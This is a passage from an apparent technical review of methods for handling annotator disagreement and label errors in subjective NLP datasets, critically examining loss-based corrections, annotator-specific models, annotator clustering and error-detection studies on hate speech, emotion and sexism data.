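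Jinadu and Ding expected the Gab labels to vary less than the GoEmotions labels, because the Gab annotators were trained undergraduates who probably had similar backgrounds. The GoEmotions annotators were crowdworkers in India. But Sarumi and colleagues report nearly the same agreement for both datasets, 0.25 for Gab and 0.27 for GoEmotions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

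### How the method corrects a label

Jinadu and Ding started from the design that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had tested on the same two datasets, with a shared network and one annotator head per person. They added a correction based on the loss:

1. Compute the loss of each annotator's head on the labels that annotator gave.
2. Fit a mixture model with two groups to that annotator's losses.
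3. Use the mixture to estimate how likely each label is to belong to the high-loss group.
4. Train on a combined loss that gives labels in the high-loss group less influence.

Fitting a separate mixture for each annotator allows for the fact that some people are harder to predict than others. The combined loss on one label is

(1 − w) L_MT + ψ w L_G

- **w** is the probability, according to the mixture, that the label belongs to the annotator's high-loss group.
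- **L_MT** is the multitask loss, which measures how badly the annotator's head predicts the recorded label.
- **L_G** is the loss measured against the model's own guess instead of the recorded label.
- **ψ** (the Greek letter psi) sets the strength of the correction. Jinadu and Ding intend a higher ψ to make the heads' predictions more alike, and a lower ψ to preserve more disagreement.

With ψ = 1, this is the label blending that Arazo and colleagues used, because the cross-entropy loss on a blend of the recorded label y and the prediction z splits into two parts:

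−Σ [(1 − w) y_k + w z_k] ln p_k = (1 − w)(−Σ y_k ln p_k) + w (−Σ z_k ln p_k)

The first sum is the loss on the recorded label, and the second is the loss on the guess. Jinadu and Ding apply the formula to each annotator's head and multiply the second sum by ψ.

Suppose an annotator records "hateful" and the model guesses "not hateful". The table gives the guess's share of the total weight for the three values of ψ that Jinadu and Ding tested:

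| ψ | Guess's share if w = 0.9 | Guess's share if w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 96% |

Even at the lowest setting of ψ, the guess outweighs the annotator's label in both cases. Lowering ψ mainly reduces how much the flagged example influences the model. When w is 0.9, the total weight falls from 1 to 0.55 at ψ = 0.5, and to 0.325 at ψ = 0.25. If the mixture wrongly assigns a sincere label a high probability of being noise, none of these settings protects that label.

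Whether the correction helps also depends on the head's prediction. If the head has learned the annotator's usual judgments, its prediction could correct a mistaken label. A head trained on little data will probably predict the most common answer. In GoEmotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, six had fewer than 100, and some had never answered "yes" for a given emotion.

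### How different the two loss groups are

Jinadu and Ding checked how many labels in each group matched the majority:

| Dataset | Low-loss labels that match the majority | High-loss labels that match the majority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 55.43% | 48.94% | 6.5 points |
| GoEmotions | 52.84% | 48.65% | 4.2 points |

Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small for a method described in the paper's abstract as able to "cleanly separate agreeing and disagreeing annotations". If the two groups in each dataset were the same size, treating every low-loss label as a majority label and every high-loss label as a minority label would be right 53% of the time on Gab and 52% on GoEmotions, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Dropping 1,000 high-loss Gab labels would remove about 511 minority labels and 489 majority labels.

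An ideal model of pooled yes-or-no labels would completely separate majority from minority labels by loss, because every majority label would have a loss below ln 2 and every minority label a loss above it. Annotator heads that fit their annotators well should weaken this link between high loss and minority labels. The small gap could therefore mean the heads had learned individual views, but the prediction scores make it more likely that they had learned very little.

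The percentages are also too low to describe all the labels. When three people answer a yes-or-no question, at least two give the majority answer, so at least 67% of the labels must match the majority. Belay and colleagues found that annotators agreed unanimously on about 75% of Gab posts. If the remaining posts have three labels each, about 92% of all Gab labels match the majority. But if the two loss groups together contain all the labels, the overall share that matches the majority must be between 49% and 55%.

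The mismatch is larger on GoEmotions. At most 4.0% of the labels for each of the six emotions are "yes", so always answering "no" would match at least 96% of individual labels, and the majority label must match at least as many. Jinadu and Ding may have used a balanced sample or averaged the figures differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the direction of the gap is more informative than its size.

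### Two peaks can come from a rare answer

Jinadu and Ding also plotted the losses of one annotator's labels and found two peaks, which they interpret as one group of labels that agree with the majority and another that disagree. But two peaks can also appear simply because one answer is much rarer than the other.

A model that has learned only that 9.4% of Gab posts are hateful would give every post that probability. Each "not hateful" label would then have a loss of −ln 0.906 = 0.10, and each "hateful" label a loss of −ln 0.094 = 2.36. The losses would form two separate peaks even though the model ignores the text. If all three annotators called a post hateful, their labels would all fall in the high-loss peak despite matching the majority.

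For "fear" in GoEmotions, the same kind of model would produce a loss of 0.02 on "no fear" labels and 4.14 on "fear" labels. A mixture fitted to those losses would flag every "fear" label, and the correction would pull them toward "no fear". An annotator with 100 labels would have only one or two "fear" labels on average, too few to characterize a separate group of losses.

Real models do better than this one, so some of the losses in the high peak may well come from minority labels. To find out how many, researchers would need to compare minority and majority labels separately for each recorded answer. Otherwise, a link between loss and minority status could arise partly because "yes" is rare.

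### Hate-speech results

Jinadu and Ding compared four models, two trained on majority labels and two trained on individual labels through annotator heads. One model in each pair included the loss correction. They ran each model five times with different random seeds, then repeated the experiment after adding errors at a rate of 20%.

Here are the F1 scores on the Gab data, with their spread across runs. F1 combines precision (here, the share of a model's positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

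| Model | No added errors | 20% added errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 48.0 ± 5.4 | 41.7 ± 4.7 |
| Majority labels, corrected | 49.3 ± 5.6 | 46.0 ± 5.2 |
| Annotator heads | 45.6 ± 2.9 | 45.6 ± 2.9 |
| Annotator heads, corrected | 50.3 ± 3.2 | 51.6 ± 2.3 |

The correction raised the score of the annotator heads by 4.7 points without added errors and by 5.9 points with them. These are the method's best results, because both gains are larger than the spread across runs. The comparison with ordinary training is less convincing, because without added errors the corrected heads beat the plain majority model by only 2.4 points, less than the spread of either model. The corrected heads also scored slightly higher with added errors than without them, which is more likely random variation than a benefit of wrong labels.

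All these scores are close to what a model could get without reading the posts. For a single class, F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The uncorrected heads had a precision of 49.6% and a recall of 49.9%, which would give an F1 of 49.7, but the reported F1 is 45.6. The reported scores are therefore probably averages over the two classes, "hateful" and "not hateful".

On that reading, a model that calls every post "not hateful" has an average precision of 45.3%, counting its precision on the unused class as zero, an average recall of 50% and an F1 of 47.5. The model that Jinadu and Ding trained on majority labels had a precision of 46.1%, a recall of 50.0% and an F1 of 48.0. Its scores varied from run to run, so it wasn't giving one answer every time, but on average it did hardly any better than a model that does.

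Models can learn this task to some extent. On the same corpus, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues reported an F1 of 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels and 59.5 for a model with a separate head for each annotator. Those scores appear to be for the hateful class alone, where a model that always answered "not hateful" would score zero.

### Emotion results

On GoEmotions, Jinadu and Ding report accuracy for each emotion. Without added errors, the four models had these averages across the six emotions:

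- Majority labels: 44.3%
- Majority labels, corrected: 46.7%
- Annotator heads: 59.7%
- Annotator heads, corrected: 67.5%

The corrected heads did best on every emotion, beating the uncorrected heads by 5.7 to 10.8 points. But a model that always answered "no" would have an ordinary accuracy of at least about 96% on the full dataset. Either these scores use a balanced sample or a different definition of accuracy, or the models did much worse than a constant answer. Four of the six plain majority scores are below 45%, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss on any yes-or-no question.

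Jinadu and Ding partly credit their heads' strong results to manifold mixup, which trains a network on blends of its internal representations of two examples. They also write that their heads exceeded the earlier results on these data. However, the two sets of numbers are not comparable, because Jinadu and Ding describe their scores as accuracy, while Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues reported F1. In that earlier study, annotator heads beat the majority model on only two of the six emotions when it used the full dataset.

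The advantage of the heads disappeared after Jinadu and Ding added errors:

| Emotion | Majority model, corrected: no added errors | Majority model, corrected: 20% added errors | Heads, corrected: no added errors | Heads, corrected: 20% added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 43.4 ± 3.6 | 49.9 ± 3.0 | 66.7 ± 4.6 | 48.3 ± 3.0 |
| Disgust | 34.2 ± 3.1 | 48.9 ± 4.9 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 46.3 ± 4.9 |
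| Fear | 49.1 ± 5.7 | 49.1 ± 3.5 | 69.8 ± 6.1 | 47.1 ± 3.1 |
| Joy | 54.6 ± 5.0 | 50.4 ± 6.1 | 67.0 ± 4.4 | 48.8 ± 3.6 |
| Sadness | 51.8 ± 3.8 | 49.5 ± 4.9 | 67.9 ± 3.9 | 47.8 ± 1.9 |
| Surprise | 46.9 ± 6.1 | 49.2 ± 2.9 | 68.9 ± 3.5 | 49.0 ± 3.4 |

With added errors, the corrected majority model scored 0.2 to 2.7 points higher than the corrected annotator heads on all six emotions. These leads are smaller than the spreads, so they don't show that the majority model is better, but they contradict the idea that annotator heads made the method robust on this dataset.

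Jinadu and Ding write that adding errors reduced performance less for models with annotator heads than for majority models. But in their results, the average fell by 19.6 points for the corrected heads and 15.8 points for the uncorrected heads, while the averages for the two majority models rose by 2.8 points with the correction and 1.0 point without it. Elsewhere, they acknowledge the drop for the heads and suggest that it may come from how they added errors or from the number of annotators.

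More simply, the added errors left all four models near chance. The 24 scores on the altered data, one for each model and emotion, all lie between 43.6% and 50.4%. Some of the majority models had scored far below 50% before the errors were added, so moving toward chance improved their scores. The correction helped a little, raising the average for the heads from 43.9% to 47.9%, but a classifier with either average is probably not useful.

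### What changing ψ did

Those results for the corrected heads use ψ = 0.5. Here is how the heads scored with other settings and no added errors:

| Setting | Gab F1 | GoEmotions accuracy, average of six emotions |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| ψ = 0.25 | 48.1 | 57.0 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 50.3 | 67.5 |
| ψ = 1 | 47.9 | 55.6 |

On GoEmotions, the correction lowered the average score at two of the three values of ψ. At ψ = 1, it did worse than no correction on every emotion. The reported benefit depends on choosing the right ψ, and Jinadu and Ding acknowledge they have no clear way to choose it. If they picked 0.5 because it gave the best test scores, the gains would probably be smaller on new data.

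A fairer test of whether the method preserves opinions is how well each head predicts its own annotator. Jinadu and Ding report that accuracy, along with the variance of the heads' predictions, averaged over only two runs:

| ψ | Gab: accuracy for individual annotators | Gab: prediction variance | GoEmotions: accuracy for individual annotators | GoEmotions: prediction variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
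| 0.25 | 59.48% | 14.38% | 49.92% | 17.74% |
| 0.5 | 63.82% | 13.59% | 50.11% | 17.53% |
| 1 | 58.67% | 13.01% | 49.85% | 17.46% |

On Gab, ψ = 0.5 gave the best predictions of individual annotators by more than four points. On GoEmotions, accuracy stayed at about 50% for every setting. Neither comparison included heads without the correction, so the results can't show whether the correction helped the heads learn individual views.

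The variance measures how much the heads disagree about an item:

variance = (number of "yes" predictions × number of "no" predictions) / (number of predictions)²

If 15 of 18 heads predict "no" and three predict "yes", the variance is 45/324, or 13.9%. It is zero when all the heads agree and 25% when they split evenly.

In both datasets, the variance falls steadily as ψ rises, as Jinadu and Ding intended, but the effect is small, at 1.4 points on Gab and 0.3 points on GoEmotions. The variance in their table is lowest at ψ = 1, but in their text they place the minimum at ψ = 0.5 and describe an improvement in agreement with the majority of 18% on Gab and about 14% on GoEmotions. In that passage, "variance" may mean departures from the majority label rather than disagreement among the heads, since one of their captions describes it that way.

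A high variance doesn't mean that the heads have preserved real disagreement either. "Yes" makes up at most 4.0% of the labels for any of the six emotions, so the average variance among the annotators is at most about 3.8%. The heads' variance is about 17.5%, more than four times that limit. If Jinadu and Ding measured the heads' variance on the full dataset, most of it did not reflect disagreement among the annotators.

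### Whether the corrected labels were errors

Jinadu and Ding define an incorrect annotation as a label that the annotator would not typically give to that item. This is a sensible definition for opinion data because it judges each label against the annotator's own usual labeling. But they assume that incorrect labels are more likely to be found among those that disagree with the majority. Nobody asked the annotators about the flagged labels or had other people review them, so the study can't show how many of the high-loss labels were mistakes.

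We also can't tell from the study's main scores whether the correction fixes mistakes or removes real opinions, because those scores measure agreement with the majority label. Suppose two annotators label a post "not hateful" and a third sincerely labels it "hateful". If the correction makes the model's head for the third annotator predict "not hateful", the model may agree with the majority more often, even though it has lost a real opinion. Correcting a "hateful" label given by mistake would improve the score in the same way.

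Jinadu and Ding knew which labels they had changed to add errors, so they could have avoided this problem by comparing w for those labels with w for the original minority labels. A useful correction would give much higher values to the changed labels. They reported only how well the models predicted labels after training, not whether the mixture found the errors.

Jinadu and Ding note that researchers usually study label errors by having people re-annotate a subset of the data, which costs much more for subjective tasks, and they leave this for future work. Later methods look for evidence outside the loss. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to separate noise from systematic disagreement. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) describes giving a language model a task and its recorded label, and treating the model's failure to copy that label as a sign of error.

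The study shows a weak association between high loss and minority labels and, on the Gab data, that the correction can improve annotator heads' predictions. It only suggests that the correction repairs mistakes while keeping opinions. The theoretical case for linking high loss to minority labels is stronger than the evidence from this experiment, and anyone who cites the study for that link should also give the gaps of 6.5 and 4.2 points.

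## Training on each annotator's labels instead of the majority vote

A model trained on one aggregated label per text never sees the minority's answers. If its high losses come from those missing answers, then restoring them, along with the identity of the person who gave each one, should make some suspicious texts easier to learn. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, tested this on three collections of social media posts:

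| | Multi-Domain Agreement | Social Bias Inference Corpus | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the tweet offensive? | Did the author intend to offend? | Is the post supportive, neutral or hate speech? |
| Posts | 10,440 | 45,318 | 39,565 |
| Annotators | 819 | 307 | 7,912 |
| Average labels per post | 5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Average labels per annotator | 64 | 479 | 17 |

### Low confidence on disputed posts

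Anand and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on the aggregated labels for five epochs. They compared its confidence in each label (the label's average probability across epochs) with the share of annotators who chose the majority label. The correlations were 0.44 on Multi-Domain Agreement, 0.37 on the Social Bias data and 0.45 on Measuring Hate Speech.

The classifier was less confident about posts that had divided the annotators, even though it had no information about how they voted. The link is moderate, since agreement accounts for only 14% to 20% of the variation in confidence (the squared correlations). Unusual wording and mistakes could explain much of the rest.

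### Giving the model the annotator's identity

Anand and colleagues then trained DisCo ("Distribution from Context"), a model that takes both a text and an annotator as input. It estimates P(label | text, annotator), whereas an ordinary classifier estimates P(label | text). For the online comment that divides its annotators, DisCo could give "hateful" a probability of 0.9 for one person and 0.1 for another. Jinadu and Ding used annotator heads for the same purpose. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of such models, DisCo combines its predictions for many annotators to estimate how a whole population would answer.

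DisCo makes a separate prediction for each annotator, so every label has its own confidence. Over all the data, DisCo's confidence was still clearly lower for minority labels than for majority ones. It also still fell as disagreement rose, with correlations of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.51 in the order of the table. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the first set, because a disputed post now contributes its minority labels too. A filter that dropped the labels with the lowest confidence would remove minority labels at a higher rate than majority ones.

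Anand and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Some minority labels may be mistakes, or the model may be unable to learn individual views well enough. Their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the order reverses on some posts

The main evidence for DisCo is that it was more confident in minority labels than in majority ones on posts where the ordinary classifier's confidence in the aggregated label was below 0.5. This held in all three datasets. Anand and colleagues conclude that DisCo can learn from answers that a majority vote discards.

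However, part of this result may come from how the posts were selected. In a two-label dataset, an ordinary classifier that gives the majority label an average probability of 0.3 gives the minority label 0.7, so it already favors the minority label on every selected post. DisCo may simply be picking up the same patterns in the text.

The order can reverse even for an ideal model that has no information about annotators. Suppose 70% of all possible annotators would call a tweet offensive, but three of the five who saw it chose "not offensive".

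1. A five-person panel drawn from this population has a "not offensive" majority 16.3% of the time. An ideal classifier trained on majority votes therefore gives that label a probability of 0.163, and the tweet falls below the 0.5 cutoff.
2. An ideal classifier trained on individual labels, but not told who gave them, gives "offensive" 0.7 and "not offensive" 0.3.
3. The panel's minority label, "offensive", now has the higher confidence.

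The same thing happens whenever an odd-sized panel votes against the wider population on a two-label question.

The argument is weaker for Measuring Hate Speech, which has three labels. A classifier could give them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so the aggregated label could rank first with a probability below 0.5. The dataset's aggregated label also comes from a statistical model rather than a vote. The model combines ratings on ten scales into one score, and the label depends on which of three ranges the score falls in. DisCo learned only each annotator's answer to the hate speech question, and that answer can differ from the aggregated label without being a minority answer.

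A fairer test would be to train a third model on the same individual labels without the annotators' identities, or to shuffle those identities before training DisCo. If minority labels still had the higher confidence on the selected posts, knowing the annotator would not be the reason. Anand and colleagues trained only DisCo on individual labels, so we can't tell how much of the effect would remain without the correct identities.

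### When the majority is mistaken

Anand and colleagues also read some of the posts on which the two models differed most. In one group, the ordinary classifier's confidence in the majority label was below 0.5 and DisCo's confidence in the minority label was above 0.9. Most annotators had called one of these posts offensive, though it compared something favorably with Nero's poetry. Anand and colleagues judged the majority labels in this group inaccurate and the minority labels more suitable.

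If they are right, the ordinary classifier was uncertain about these labels for a good reason, and a small-loss filter would have correctly flagged them. The examples therefore support the rule that high loss suggests a wrong label, and they fit poorly with the title's advice not to blame the data.

Anand and colleagues also found the opposite pattern. On some posts, the ordinary classifier was confident in the majority label and DisCo gave the minority label a probability below 0.1. One post asked whether a man had really died of COVID-19, and a minority of annotators had called it offensive. The researchers considered the minority labels inaccurate. In both sets of examples, they assumed that each post had a correct label and relied on their own reading of posts they had selected. The examples show that either the majority or the minority can be wrong, but they are not evidence that DisCo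 preserved two valid opinions about the same post.

### Learning two answers to one post

A better test of that is whether DisCo confidently predicts different labels for different annotators of the same post, which a model given only the text can't do. For posts on which annotators disagreed, Anand and colleagues counted how many different labels DisCo had learned with confidence above 0.5.

On the two datasets with two labels, DisCo learned one label for more than half of the disputed posts and both labels for a notable share. On Measuring Hate Speech, it learned one label for over 75% of the disputed posts and several for about 12%.

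So the annotator's identity makes some disputed labels learnable. But these figures describe labels that DisCo trained on, and a network can memorize a person's answer to a particular post. High confidence on those labels doesn't show that DisCo could predict the same person's answer to a new post.

DisCo had a higher F1 than the ordinary classifier on only one dataset, Measuring Hate Speech (0.75 against 0.68). Both scored 0.78 on Multi-Domain Agreement, and DisCo was slightly behind on the Social Bias data (0.78 against 0.80). Measuring Hate Speech had the fewest labels per annotator, so knowledge of individual annotators is unlikely to explain DisCo's lead there.

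### How many labels each annotator needs

Anand and colleagues attribute DisCo's weak result on Measuring Hate Speech to the small number of labels per person, 17 on average. This is plausible, because 17 labels reveal little about someone's views on hate speech. But this dataset also has a third label and fewer annotators per post, so comparing three datasets can't show which difference caused the weak result.

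A much larger study found no clear effect of label counts. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, including all three that Anand and colleagues used. For each annotator, they measured how often that person disagreed with others and what share of the texts they had left unlabeled. They then related both measures to the algorithms' squared prediction error, scaled so that 1 is the largest possible error:

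| An increase of one standard deviation in | Change in error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with other annotators | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Share of texts left unlabeled | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

For yes-or-no predictions, an increase of 0.025 means 2.5 more wrong answers per 100. People who often disagreed were harder to predict, but people who had labeled less were not noticeably harder.

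This weakens the explanation by Anand and colleagues without ruling it out. Lowmanstone and colleagues compared annotators within the same dataset, and in Measuring Hate Speech nearly everyone gave a similar number of labels, so the comparison can't show what would happen if each gave several hundred. Their regression also estimates a single effect of label counts for all annotators, which could hide a benefit for dissenters. A dissenter's own labels should matter more, because someone who nearly always sides with the majority is easy to predict from other people's labels.

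Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, found a similar pattern on a harder task. Crowdworkers decided how one passage relates to the next, for instance as its cause or as a contrast. The data had 164 workers, about ten labels per item and an average of 448 labels per worker. Yung and colleagues tested how often three models predicted a particular worker's label:

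| Model | 5 possible labels | 17 possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 44% | 28% |
| One head per annotator | 34% | 10% |
| Annotator embeddings | 84% | 44% |

An annotator embedding is a list of learned numbers that represents a person and becomes part of the model's input. It worked much better than giving each annotator a separate head, which did worse than ignoring the annotator. Keeping individual labels therefore does not guarantee that the model will learn them.

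The embedding model was about equally accurate for workers who averaged 93 training items and those who averaged 540. But with 17 labels per person, its accuracy was only 25% for the workers who agreed least with the majority, compared with 44% to 46% for the rest. Perhaps the model needs a minimum number of labels per person, somewhere between 17 and 93, but neither study tests this directly.

Dissenters can be hard to predict because their views are unusual or because their answers are erratic. Yung and colleagues found two erratic workers who often chose "no relation" when a passage was difficult, and the model failed to predict when they would. More labels from such workers would not necessarily reveal a stable view. The researchers also examined 300 labels by hand, three for each of 100 items, and judged 11% to be errors and attributed 31% to ambiguity in the text.

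### Grouping annotators who agree

If one person's labels are too few, a model can pool them with labels from people who answer similarly. Belay and colleagues tried this in a study of sentiment, emotion and hate speech that covered 40 datasets in 18 languages. Their method needs only anonymous annotator numbers:

1. For each pair of annotators, measure agreement on the texts that both labeled.
2. Convert agreement to distance, so that people who agree more are closer together.
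3. Sort the annotators into a few groups, usually three, with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Take a majority vote within each group.
5. Train a model to predict each group's label, and combine the predictions with another vote.

In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of the 11 annotators labeled 46.3% of the texts and another only 3.9%. A model trained on the second annotator's labels alone would have little to learn from. Grouping annotators was meant to solve this problem. It reduced the imbalance but did not remove it, as the three groups had 9,736, 8,208 and 1,266 labels.

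Belay and colleagues reported results for 15 datasets on which they could compare groups with individuals. Here are the F1 scores on five of them, averaged over classes:

| Dataset | Majority labels | One head per annotator | One head per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin, sentiment | 23.5 | 25.1 | 62.5 |
| Mozambican Portuguese, sentiment | 26.5 | 32.9 | 62.3 |
| Moroccan Arabic, sentiment | 50.3 | 33.0 | 52.2 |
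| English, hate speech | 47.4 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Igbo, hate speech | 83.7 | 88.2 | 84.0 |

Heads for groups of annotators beat heads for individual annotators on 11 of the 15 datasets, and the average rose from 57.2 to 64.1. Most of that gain came from the three sentiment datasets in the table. On the other 12, the average rose only from 63.9 to 65.4.

The comparison with majority labels is less reliable. In the Pidgin data, 55% of the texts are negative, and a model that always answered "negative" would score about 23.7. The majority-trained model scored 23.5. For Mozambican Portuguese, always answering "neutral" would score 26.5, the same as the majority-trained model. On the Gab corpus of English hate speech data, the majority-trained model scored 47.4, which also matches the score for always giving the same answer. These three models apparently failed to learn the task, so beating them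 is weak evidence for the value of individual labels.

Belay and colleagues also scored every method against the majority label, so their results show that grouping can help predict the majority's answer but don't show whether it preserves minority views. The vote within each group could still discard the label of an annotator who disagrees with the rest of the group.

### What the majority label hides

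A model may not learn where people disagree, even with many labels from each annotator. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Each dialect had three native speakers who labeled all of its comments as sexist or not, so each person gave more than 2,100 labels. The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

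Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of those splits. On clear test cases, the annotators were right 98.3% of the time on average. When they saw 96 earlier comments again, they repeated their own label 93.4% of the time.

Bazaid and Zubiaga first trained two Arabic language models on majority labels and prompted GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, to do the same task. All three models were wrong on 30% to 45% of the contested comments, but on only 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. When a model contradicts the majority on a contested comment, it always agrees with the third annotator, but the usual score counts this as an error.

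The models also made opposite kinds of errors despite their similar scores. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra had an F1 of 0.799, and the better of the two Arabic models had 0.771. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to label too many comments sexist, including religious advice about modest dress that all three annotators had accepted. The Arabic models more often missed sexism that contained no open insults, such as remarks about a wife's duty to obey.

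They then trained the Arabic models in two other ways. One used soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer, and the other used a separate output head for each annotator. When they trained and tested within one dialect, average F1 was nearly the same for the three methods, between 0.751 and 0.755. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes was 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with annotator heads. Most individual comparisons were too uncertain to establish an improvement.

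Soft labels usually brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments, but further from them on unanimous ones. This would happen if the model became less certain about every comment.

Neither method reliably found the contested comments. The heads tended to agree with one another, and when they disagreed, it was often over comments that were not contested. On every test set, they had a lower F1 for finding contested comments than a rule that marked every comment as contested. Differences between heads are therefore a poor basis for deciding which high-loss labels reflect real disagreement.

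### What individual labels cost

Individual labels are easy to keep if a dataset already has them, but many datasets contain only the aggregated result. Training a separate model for each annotator can also take a lot of space. Belay and colleagues used a 2.24 GB model, so copies for 11 annotators would need about 25 GB, and copies for the 82 annotators of GoEmotions about 184 GB. Separate heads or embeddings need much less space because the annotators share one network.

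A model that identifies annotators by number has learned nothing about a new annotator. Background information can help, but it raises privacy concerns. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that adding either demographic details or survey answers improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%. Adding annotator numbers to a model that used only demographic details raised its average error from 0.77 to 0.80 points. In an earlier model on the same data, using the numbers reduced the error from 0.81 to 0.61, so their value depends on the model's design. *QuMAB* (2025) describes a model that also learns how annotators' answers relate to one another, and credits this for the model's good results after some labels were removed at random.

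Sometimes the aim is only to learn how opinion divides, not who holds which view. The competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) scored these as separate tasks, because a model can predict a 70/30 split without identifying which people make up the 30%. In the study by Yung and colleagues, the embedding model came closer to the actual split when there were five possible labels, but a simpler model trained directly on the splits did better when there were 17. The simpler model can also be trained without a record of who gave each label.

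## Telling annotation errors from disagreement

Knowing who gave a label can help a model predict the label, but it doesn't show whether that person meant it. An accidental label and a sincere minority view can have the same loss. To separate them, researchers have collected other information, such as the annotator's reasons, a second label from the same person, or the labels of people with a similar background.

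### Asking annotators for their reasons

For VariErr, a dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, four annotators labeled 500 sentence pairs by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their labels. Each annotator later read all 1,933 anonymized explanations, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepted their own explanation.

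In one pair, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither", because the first sentence gives no maximum price. Another chose "contradiction", reasoning that the price was 5 or 6 cents. That annotator rejected this explanation on review, so "contradiction" counts as an error, even though two other judges accepted the explanation.

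This definition lets annotators decide which of their own labels were wrong, whatever the majority thinks. But they reviewed their own explanations next to everyone else's, and an annotator may have withdrawn a defensible label after reading three good arguments for another. The procedure is also slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes per pair for all four combined.

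### How well other signals found the errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether signals that are easier to obtain could find the same errors. Each method ranked the dataset's 878 labels from most to least suspicious, and each ranking was scored by average precision. This is calculated by finding, at each true error, the share of labels up to and including that point that are errors, then averaging those shares. If a list has two errors, in first and fourth place, the shares are 100% and 50%, so the average precision is 75%. A random order scores 14.7%, the share of all labels that are errors.

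| Ranking method | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| Training dynamics (three versions) | 17.7 to 22.8 |
| GPT-4's judgement of the explanations | 31.3 |
| Number of annotators who chose the label | 40.8 |
| Number of approvals from other annotators | 46.5 |
| Number of annotators, with ties broken by training dynamics | 50.4 |

The training-dynamics scores, which come from a model's outputs across epochs, did poorly on their own. The one closest to the small-loss rule flags labels to which the model gave a low average probability, and it scored 22.8%. The weakest compares each label's losses across epochs with those of labels already known to be right or wrong. Despite this extra information, it scored 17.7%, only 3 points better than a random order.

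Of the 100 labels that each of these scores ranked as most suspicious, only 18 to 24 were errors. Another 18 to 30 were the only valid label for their sentence pair. The rest, roughly half or more, were valid labels on pairs with several valid answers, so dropping the top 100 would have removed more real disagreement than mistakes.

However, the model that produced these scores was trained on only 500 sentence pairs, so its probabilities may be a poor indicator of which labels are plausible. A model with more training data might do better.

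By contrast, rare labels were more often errors. Of the 100 labels with the least support among the four annotators, 42 were errors, almost three times the overall rate. This is partly due to the definition of an error, which requires only one rejection for a label that one person chose but three for a label that three people chose. The definition doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because annotators failed to approve only 11% of their own explanations. If every explanation had the same chance of rejection, at most 11% of the labels in any group would be errors.

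This limits any claim that minority labels are mostly valid opinions. On this task, a label's rarity was much better evidence of a mistake than its training dynamics. Still, 58 of those 100 labels were valid, so dropping them all would have removed more valid labels than errors.

A label's rarity in a larger crowd was a weaker sign of error. The same sentence pairs had labels from 100 crowdworkers, and ranking by those counts scored 32.5%, compared with 40.8% for the counts from four annotators. Weber-Genzel and colleagues suggest that a few trained people are more useful for finding errors than many untrained ones. Another possible reason is that the four annotators made the errors, and a label that one of them would withdraw may be common in the crowd.

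Combining the annotator counts with the training-dynamics scores gave the best result. Counts from four annotators can take only four values, so many labels tie. Among labels with the same count, those the model had given a low average probability were more likely to be errors. The training-dynamics scores correlated only weakly with the counts, which helps explain why adding them improved the result. In this study, a loss-like score was most useful for comparing labels with the same amount of human support.

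Chew and colleagues propose another use for the annotators' judgements of one another, which is to test whether a dataset behaves as if each item has one right answer. They model the chance that a judge approves someone's label:

log-odds of approval = baseline + labeler + judge + item + labeler–judge pair

If everyone rejects labels on certain items, the item term varies a lot, which fits a task with one shared answer and some hard items. If certain annotators keep approving each other's labels, the pair term varies a lot, which suggests that the annotators have different standards. VariErr has only 16 pairs, including those in which annotators judge their own labels, so it can give only a rough estimate of the pair term.

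### Second looks at toxic comments

Judging hate speech is more a matter of opinion than deciding whether one sentence implies another, so the share of minority labels that are errors could be quite different for hate speech. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) studied a task closer to judging a divisive online comment. Three annotators described what Reddit comments implied, including whom the implied claim was about and whether it was negative. They later reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments, where they could see one another's answers, and sorted the disagreements by cause.

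The causes of disagreement depended on the question. When annotators disagreed about whether the implied claim was positive, neutral or negative, the most common cause was error, which accounted for disagreements on 21% of the comments. Different but valid readings accounted for 4%. When they disagreed about whether the claim concerned the past, present or future, error accounted for 4% and different but valid readings for 19%. On another 34% of the comments, their answers about time differed but were all correct at once, for instance because a comment implied more than one thing.

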